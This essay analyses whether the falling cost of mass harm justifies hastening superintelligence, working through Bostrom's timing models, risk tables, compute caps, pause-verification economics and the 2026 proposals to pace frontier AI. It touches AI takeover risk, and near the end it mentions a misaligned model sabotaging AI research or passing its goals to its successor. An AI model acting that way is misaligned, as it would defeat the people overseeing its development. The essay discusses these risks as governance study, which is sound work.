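Socher applies the same argument to disease. He suggests that a superintelligence could model every possible mutation of the pathogens that can infect people and prepare vaccines, treatments or containment plans before any outbreak. He estimates that there are about 40,000 viable virus variations. This is the most important number in his argument, but it comes from an AI tool's analysis, which is a weak basis for it, and it covers only viruses.

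Even if the figure is right, designing the vaccines would be easier than testing, making and delivering them. Giving 40,000 vaccines to eight billion people would take 320 trillion doses. If each injection protected against a hundred viruses at once, everyone would still need 400 injections. A software company can test a repair on spare machines, send it to a billion devices within days and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A vaccine needs human trials, factories and people willing to take it, and if it proves harmful, it can't be removed from those who have already had it. It would be far more practical to prepare designs in advance and manufacture only the vaccines an outbreak requires, but the disease would spread while they were being made.

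Attacks are also harder in biology. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end, but making a virus requires materials, equipment and manual work. The rapid fall in the cost of cyberattacks is therefore a poor guide to the cost of making pathogens. It is a better guide to what might happen if automated laboratories removed the manual work.

Giving defenders early access may also work fairly well in biology. A developer could let vaccine researchers use a powerful biology model before anyone else. Restricting the model afterward would still make sense, because these defenders need much longer to act on what they learn. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but building vaccine factories or fitting air filters in schools can take years.

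Biology, like computer security, also has defences that work without a separate fix for each flaw. Requiring a second proof of identity at login stops many break-ins whatever weakness the attacker hoped to use next, and cleaning indoor air reduces infections whatever the virus. Neither defence requires a list of every possible attack, so both can work even if the number of possible attacks is unlimited.

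## Building superintelligence first as a protection against other dangers

An aligned superintelligence might protect against nearly all kinds of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas clean air and stronger logins each protect against only one. The most ambitious form of the falling-cost argument is based on this hope. It holds that if people are going to build superintelligence eventually, they should build it before other technologies become too dangerous to survive without its help.

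### The order of arrival

Bostrom made this argument in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. His example was molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. He argued that superintelligence might prevent this if it came first, but that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

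He did not mean that faster is always better. In another 2003 paper, he argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the dangers using Ord's estimates for this century. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, and his figures for engineered pandemics and other new technologies, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8%. If AI comes first and then removes the other dangers, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If the other dangers all come first, the chance is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%.

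Building superintelligence first therefore lowers the total risk by about seven percentage points, but hurrying would cancel that gain if it raised the AI risk from 10% to 17%. McAleese sees this added risk as the main problem with what he calls the "reordering" strategy, since an earlier superintelligence leaves less time for alignment research. Ord's 10% also assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risk from AI, so the risk could be higher if that effort is cut short.

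People can also change the order in which the technologies arrive by slowing down the others, without speeding up AI. McAleese prefers this, though he admits it may take more international cooperation than the world can manage.

### When waiting pays

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimal model by Binder (2021) that gives a simple test for delay. Waiting pays as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the hazard rate from everything else. The overall chance of survival is

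**e^(−X) × (1 − AI risk at launch)**

where X is the cumulative risk from other dangers during the wait.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that five years of safety work would cut this to 15%, and that other dangers add a 1% risk over those five years. Launching now gives an 80% chance of survival, and waiting gives 0.99 × 0.85, or about 84%. Waiting no longer improves the odds once the other dangers reach about 1.2% a year, because the roughly 6% risk over five years cancels the gain in AI safety.

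The break-even point depends on how much the five years achieve:

| AI risk after five years, starting from 20% | Other dangers at which waiting stops paying |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4% a year |
| 15% | 1.2% a year |
| 18% | 0.5% a year |
| 19.5% | 0.12% a year |

Most of these thresholds are high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their parameters to put today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, and Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, spread over a hundred years, is about 0.03% a year. At these rates, waiting is clearly better unless safety research makes almost no progress, as in the last row. So anyone who wants to hurry needs to show either that the other dangers are much greater than these estimates or that extra time would do little for alignment.

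The test also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate the other dangers. If it only halved them, they would have to be twice as large to justify the same launch date.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. By Ord's figures, the combined existential risk from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters is about 0.003% a year, so delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

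That comparison leaves out the technologies that the falling-cost argument is about. McAleese considers them the strongest reason to hurry, and thinks their total risk this century may be about as large as AI's. But a one-year delay should be weighed against one year of that risk. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% comes to about 0.09% a year. Even if all of it fell within the next ten years, it would be about 0.9% a year. On his guesses, one year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%, so waiting would still be better. This conclusion depends on the guess about safety progress, which McAleese calls very uncertain.

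If the cost of causing mass harm keeps falling, the risk from other dangers will rise above 0.1% a year. If that risk doubles every five years, it will pass 1.2% a year after about eighteen years. Waiting would be worthwhile only until then, provided safety research kept up its pace. In this example, the falling cost of harm is a reason to finish protective AI by that time, but not long before it.

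### AI speeds up the danger too

The test leaves out AI's effect on the other dangers. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay posted on several forums, argues that in the near future AI will increase one of these dangers rather than reduce it. Nobody today can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because the necessary science doesn't exist. But AI will speed up science in general. If it packs a century of biology into ten years, a malicious scientist might have the knowledge by 2036, even if every AI model refuses to help him directly.

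The technologies that superintelligence is supposed to arrive before may speed up along with AI, which is a serious problem for the ordering argument. If a catastrophic pathogen is thirty years away at today's pace and superintelligence is ten years away, superintelligence has a twenty-year lead. But if AI makes biology five times as fast for the last five of those ten years, biologists will have made thirty years of progress by the time superintelligence arrives, and the lead will be gone.

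If the fast period lasted only one year, biologists would make just fourteen years of progress, and superintelligence would still come well before the pathogen, but researchers would have only that year to study AI at close to its final strength. The essay likewise concludes that the risk from AI-assisted biology is lowest in the worlds where the risk of an AI takeover is highest.

The essay is less convincing about the total danger, because it shows that the danger would come sooner but not that it would be greater. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, passing through a dangerous stage of technology ten times as fast cuts the total risk from that stage by nine-tenths, and the gain disappears only if the rush makes each year ten times as dangerous. The essay concedes that AI-driven research might be no more dangerous per discovery. Its stronger argument is that governments would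 have less time to notice each new danger and respond, which could easily make each year more dangerous, though nobody knows by how much.

The essay also claims that the balance between attack and defense doesn't matter here, because once the science advances far enough, the ability to build an extinction-level pathogen goes from zero to more than zero whatever the balance is. The ability does increase either way, but the decision whether to hurry depends on how large the risk becomes, and the balance affects that a great deal. If new science leads to one serious attempt every ten years and one attempt in ten succeeds, the hazard rate is 1% a year, close to the break-even point in the first example. If the same science provides defenses that stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the rate is 0.01% a year, which hardly affects the timing.

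The essay finally argues that AI could remove the danger completely only by controlling what people can do. As long as people are free to use advanced biology, somebody can misuse it. The author doesn't think government policing avoids this, because AI makes policing harder unless the AI has a totalitarian grip on society.

This is probably right for complete protection. Bostrom's own remedy for a vulnerable world was policing good enough to stop nearly every plot, and a superintelligence that did the same job would need similar powers. But incomplete protection is worth having too, and DNA screening and clean air reduce the risk while restricting very few people. One commenter on the essay suggests steering AI toward narrow systems that detect biological hazards and can't do much else. He expects this to delay the danger for a long time, though not indefinitely. If he is right, the case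 for building superintelligence early is weaker, because a safer kind of AI could limit the danger while alignment research continued.

Another commenter complains that the same reasoning would have condemned the internet in 1995. The internet has made it easier to learn laboratory methods, buy equipment and find people who share a violent obsession, and he guesses that it has at least quadrupled the risk from malicious work on pathogens. That would be a good reply to somebody who wanted to ban AI on these grounds alone, but the essay's main claim is only that protection from pathogens is a bad reason to speed AI up. The comparison doesn't answer that claim, because few people would have recommended the internet as a defense against bioterrorism.

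### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

The essay treats better medicine as a separate reason for hurrying. It rejects that reason too, because of the risk of extinction, but grants that AI could at least deliver the medicine. Bostrom's 2026 paper relies mainly on the medical argument. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including old age.

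Bostrom explicitly considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − extinction risk) × 1,400 years is greater than 40 years, which is true for any risk below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

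People can also wait, and then much smaller risks become worth avoiding. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, and he calculates the delay that gives the living the longest average life:

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
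| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the mistake by rerunning the model, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

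The longest delays come when safety work makes progress slowly. If it is fast, a few years are enough, and if it achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait. In the top right corner, people accept a 95% risk of extinction, which follows from the assumptions even though it looks absurd at first. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, which is more than 40.

Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences, some of which delay the best launch date while others bring it forward. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch immediately. If extra years also become less valuable the more of them a person has, the best delay is 1.1 years, when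 the risk of extinction at launch is still 17.9%.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. By Bostrom's basic formula, with the same 20% risk and 10% annual progress, someone with 60 years left should wait about four years, until the risk is down to 13%. Someone with ten years left should accept an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. Bostrom adds that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

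### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work.

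In his scenarios, safety work after that point cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%. Safety work therefore removes almost half of the risk in the first 1.3 years, but at 5% a year it removes less than a quarter of what is left over the next five. This is why the best pause in his results is so often exactly 1.3 years.

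One scenario shows the reasoning behind the advice to go fast. In it, AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is about nine months, which puts the launch at 5.8 years with a remaining risk of about 9.4%. If AGI were available immediately, the best pause would be 1.3 years, with a remaining risk of about 10.5%. Hurrying therefore adds about one percentage point of extinction risk and brings the launch forward by four and a half years.

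That bargain depends on the pause, because people who rush to AGI and deploy it at once face the full 20%, compared with about 15.5% if they had deployed it at once on the original schedule. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for long. The scenario also assumes that researchers learn just as much from the finished system despite having five fewer years to prepare. That seems doubtful, since they would have less time to develop the tests and theories they need.

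A fixed pause is not the best policy when nobody knows how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress, using the tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. These risks are higher than before because the starting risk can now be anything from 1% to 99%. Bostrom deliberately made the tests too weak to reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, so better tests would presumably help more.

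Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push AI development into military programs, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose interests count

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about them. He also thinks that most people wouldn't accept a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or even a 1% chance, in return for living to 1,000. He complains that the paper never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

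Commenters on the forum version raised similar objections. Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. habryka argued that, by the same analysis, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

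Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only the interests of living people matter; they are one part of his more complicated view. He thinks governments come closer to serving current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He also noted that we can study how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it. This fairly answers the complaint about consent, but not habryka's complaint. Most people care whether humanity survives after they die, and giving this even a little weight changes the results a great deal.

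The commenter who found the misprint recalculated the delays on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the delay goes from eight months to eleven years. Average life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. With the same assumption, every delay in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years.

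The model also treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20% of people. Both reduce the average life expectancy of the living by the same amount, but they are very different for humanity, because a population that has lost a fifth of its members can recover.

### Aging, disease and outside dangers

The dangers behind the falling-cost argument have little to do with Bostrom's numbers. His basic formula uses a death rate of 2.5% a year before superintelligence, which is what a remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies, and nearly all of those deaths are from aging and disease. His paper can still look like support for the argument because he writes that existential risk from technologies other than AI seems set to increase, and he expects that AI just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons.

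His formula also works with other dangers in place of ordinary deaths. The table below again uses a starting risk of 20% and a yearly cut of 10%, and assumes that superintelligence would end the outside danger:

| Yearly danger before superintelligence | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deaths, 2.5% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Ordinary deaths plus an outside danger of 0.1% | 4 months | 19.2% |
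| Outside danger of 1% alone | 8 years | 8.7% |
| Outside danger of 0.1% alone | 29 years | 0.9% |

The last two rows show the best delay for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. If the outside danger is 0.1% a year, that person would wait 29 years and launch when the AI risk had fallen below 1%. The outside danger alone would have to be about 2.4% a year, or 24 times as large, to justify a delay as short as eight months. Almost all of the hurry in the first row therefore comes from wanting to save people from aging and disease.

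Bostrom's own test of a more dangerous world supports the same conclusion. He doubles the death rate from 2.5% to 5% a year from the moment AGI becomes possible, which would mean about 200 million extra deaths annually. If cheap weapons killed that many people, they would be a much more urgent problem than the length of the pause. In a scenario where AGI already exists and the risk from AI starts at 20%, the higher death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months.

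The best pause also depends on how impatient people are. In this version of the model, people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, so even if ordinary mortality fell almost to zero in the same scenario, the best pause would still be 1.3 years. If they valued each later year only 1.5% less, the best pause would be 5.1 years.

In the comments, Bostrom added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people alive today even if humanity eventually recovered. This is a good reason to count disasters short of extinction too. But to match ordinary mortality, such disasters would have to kill the equivalent of a quarter of humanity every ten years.

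Bostrom also wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, he would favor a much slower pace for the sake of those now alive. Treating aging without superintelligence would partly achieve that safety. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence, because most of them could expect to live to see the launch.

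## Cheaper AI and how long restraint can last

Restraint would have to last throughout a fifty-year wait, and it gets harder as AI gets cheaper to build. The falling-cost argument therefore has a second form, in which AI itself is the dangerous technology that gets cheaper. Only a few companies can train a frontier model today, so a few governments could stop them. If costs keep falling, thousands of groups will eventually be able to build what only the leaders can build now. On this view, restraint is temporary, and people should use the time while it lasts.

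They disagree about what to use it for. Supporters of speed want careful developers to finish protective AI before careless ones can build anything comparable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should build the ability to restrain AI development now, while the chips it requires are still easy to find, even if they never use that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely.

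Suppose a careful developer could launch a protective superintelligence today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety research would cut that risk to 19%. If restraint fails during that year, a careless developer launches first, with a 50% risk. Waiting lowers the overall risk only if the chance that restraint fails is below about 3%. If the chance is 10%, waiting raises the overall risk to about 22%. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on how quickly restraint weakens and whether governments can slow that down.

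### What it costs to catch up

*Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. But matching a level of capability that someone else has already reached gets cheaper each year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance annually, and better methods and data reduce the number of operations that training takes.

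Nobody knows the second rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold improvement per year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. One calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives sixtyfold.

Suppose the first developer to reach some dangerous capability spends $1 billion on training. If methods improve threefold a year and chips improve at the current rate, a follower could match that capability for about $11 million after three years and $560,000 after five. If methods improve tenfold a year, the cost falls to about $300,000 after three years. Running a model also gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the price of achieving a fixed test score falls about fourfold a year.

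Ho gives several reasons to distrust such estimates. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a critic has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found. Some improvements also work best in large training runs. In one experiment, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale, but 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. If this pattern holds generally, a small group would save less than the estimates suggest.

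Much of the gain may also come from better data, including data from distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but this saving requires someone to pay to train the stronger model first.

### A few months behind

People who can download a capable model don't have to train one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that companies use only internally, so the lag behind the true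 frontier is longer.

The lag is also longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests.

Followers seem to be keeping pace overall without getting much closer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But followers don't need to catch up to be dangerous. In a test Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

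If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind the leading ones, then in the spring of 2027 people will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest simulated network. That limits how long early access can keep defenders ahead, unless something also slows the developers who are catching up.

### Why a fixed limit erodes

Many proposals limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. MIRI prefers this to a limit on capability because regulators can enforce it before the model exists but can measure capability only afterward, when it may be too late.

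But a fixed limit on training compute permits more capable AI every year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a law sets the limit at 10^26 operations and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer can legally train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 operations when the law passed. The table shows how much this result depends on the rate of efficiency gains.

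| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^26 operations do the work of 10^27 | Limit needed after three years to hold capability steady |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Governments can respond by lowering the limit. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes systemic risk above 10^25, though crossing either threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence.

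Lower compute limits are harder to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips, a common type in AI data centers, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, and MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find a cluster that small. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, the same sixteen chips could do equivalent work in three days. Barnett thinks this kind of control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

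Controlling chips is more practical for now, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Barnett suggests building location trackers into new chips and renting computing time to small customers instead of selling them hardware. But these controls work much better before a dangerous model exists than after, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A country also can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model.

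A pause that lasts more than a few months probably also requires some control of research. Under MIRI's draft, monitored training could use only methods that existed before the treaty. Barnett proposes tracking and interviewing researchers. This is conceivable because few people can advance the frontier, but it would stop working if AI systems did the research. It would also seriously restrict scientific freedom, and governments would have to impose it before most people saw the need.

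Barnett rates new methods as almost impossible to take back once known, while a government that refuses inspections can later accept them. Delay therefore does the most damage to controls on new methods, which are also the least popular controls.

### When the pause ends

Even if a pause holds, chips and better methods may pile up during it and make later progress abrupt. This worry is called compute overhang. If installed compute doubles every six months and methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer leaves a two-year pause with 16 times the chips and methods that are 9 times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to 144 times the original compute. Without the pause, the developer would have passed through the levels in between one at a time, and people could have studied each one.

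However, research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. In the model behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. At full speed, developers in the model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same progress takes about 6.5 months after a two-year pause and 3.6 months after a three-year pause.

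The pause still helps a great deal in Gan's model, because safety research continues throughout. If the two leading countries both pause for two years, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the probability falls only from 99% to 79%. The model also sets Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent for transition risk at 1, so taking the steps faster doesn't add to that risk. Anyone who worries about overhang presumably thinks the exponent is higher, so the model isn't evidence against their view.

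Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting the purchase of new chips, or by raising the permitted level gradually when the pause ends. Neither measure helps much if the agreement collapses. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, compares unused compute to "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff. The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put both sides' chips at risk if the deal broke down.

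### Followers depend on leaders

All these cost trends are for a world in which the leading AI companies keep improving their models. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to copy or steal. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Racing could shorten the lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

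This is a good reply to the claim that restraint by the leaders achieves nothing. Some of the fall in AI's cost is a by-product of the leaders' progress, and a pause would slow that part, though how large it is remains disputed. 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, and takes this as evidence that Chinese progress doesn't rest on copying. One model is weak evidence, since its makers could have learned from American models earlier or through published research. But it suggests that followers would keep advancing during an American pause, if more slowly.

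### The clock in Gan's model

Gan works out how long such a pause could last. In his model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

In a simplified version, the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and 13.3% of the remaining gap from diffusion. It starts at 16.7 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. When the gap is 50 points, the follower gains only 10 points a month, and near the end almost all its gains come from its own research. Closing the first half of the gap takes just under four months and the second half about eight, so a leader with a six-month lead can stop completely and stay ahead for about a year.

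An agreement can last longer because both countries stop, but each then has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. The gap in capability stays the same during an honest pause while compute keeps growing, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, and a follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to catch up. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 if it starts after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore be in time at the start of the pause, but not a year into it.

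Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors don't catch it in time and 1.0 if they do, so cheating no longer raises its expected payoff once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. At the start, inspections good enough to reach that chance reduce each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. When the time to respond shrinks to 6.9 months, the reduction reaches the full 1.5.

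That happens in month 18.9. The follower hasn't caught up by then, and inspectors could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost both countries more than the agreement is worth to them. Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so the date is an output of the example and not a forecast. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
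| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after cheating is found | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader | Never |

The main example may understate China's research speed, because it assumes the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. If China has about a seventh of America's compute, the model's square-root rule implies about 37%, and the last worthwhile month then falls between 2.5 and 8. This comparison is crude, since national chip totals are a poor guide to what each country's best developers can use.

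The clock also looks too strict because Gan assumes the leader has lost its position as soon as a cheating follower passes it. In his main example, the leader still reaches the final level first after restarting, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centers.

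The time to respond shrinks because compute grows. If an agreement also froze the supply of chips, that time would stop shrinking and the overhang would be smaller. The freeze would be expensive for chip makers and for everyone who wants to use existing models.

### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar idea. Its negotiators tried to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, to at least a year so that other countries could respond in time if it broke the agreement. One proposal for AI would set the permitted level of capability so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two or three years to get from there to a gravely dangerous system. If methods improved or a powerful model leaked, regulators would lower the permitted level or the number of chips anyone could hold.

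Gan's response time measures how soon a cheating country could overtake its rival, while breakout time measures how long it would take for anyone to have a dangerous system, regardless of who is ahead. Breakout time fits the falling-cost argument better because it covers companies and criminal groups as well as countries. It also allows for erosion, since the target is a length of time and regulators adjust everything else to meet it.

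Its weakness is that the time is hard to estimate. Inspectors could calculate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and uranium stock, but nobody knows how much work separates today's AI from a gravely dangerous system. AI also speeds up its own development, so the last stage may be the quickest. The wide margin of two or three years is meant to allow for errors in the estimate.

A pause that starts late could not meet that target just by freezing capability. In Gan's model, even at the start of the pause, a secret program with the leader's full research effort needs only 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists. By the same equations, a program with 1% of that compute would need about 51 months. If its compute kept doubling every six months, a program that began two years into the pause would need about 30 months.

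## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

Most of the plans published in the second half of 2026 would slow frontier AI by weeks or months, a much smaller step than a treaty lasting years. The slowdown would come around the point where AI systems take over building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they worry that it would leave people less and less time to study each model before the next one arrived.

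In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States, China and other countries control the pace together. More than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter released on July 28. To work out what the letter's request could mean in practice, the AI Futures Project then listed four options for American regulators, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a conditional version. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added five principles for legislation.

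| Proposal | What would slow | What would trigger it | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | Frontier development in all participating countries | An international agreement | Embedded auditors and monitoring hardware |
| Employees' letter | Automated AI development | Left open | Left open |
| AI Futures Project | Capability research at American companies | AI that fully automates software engineering | Auditors with extensive access to the companies |
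| IFP | The riskiest kinds of automated AI research | Crossing a threshold set in advance | Left open, but with federal guidelines and new verification tools |
| Amodei, September | Capability gains across the industry | Nothing further, since he would start now | Outside evaluators working inside the companies |
| Amodei, November | Use of new models in AI research, and models that lack matching safeguards | Each significantly more capable model | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |

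Plan A is the most ambitious proposal. It would make all AI research public, which makes cheating easier to notice, and refit data centers so they could run existing models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades of extra time, compared with at most a year or so if the United States acted alone. In their letter, the employees ask only for government support in developing "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its main claims, that companies are close to automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous.

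### Four options and a conditional version

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's options is a temporary pause. Companies would use all their compute to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap because it needs almost no preparation but doesn't allow careful progress.

Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors.

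Regulators could instead let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would barely slow development.

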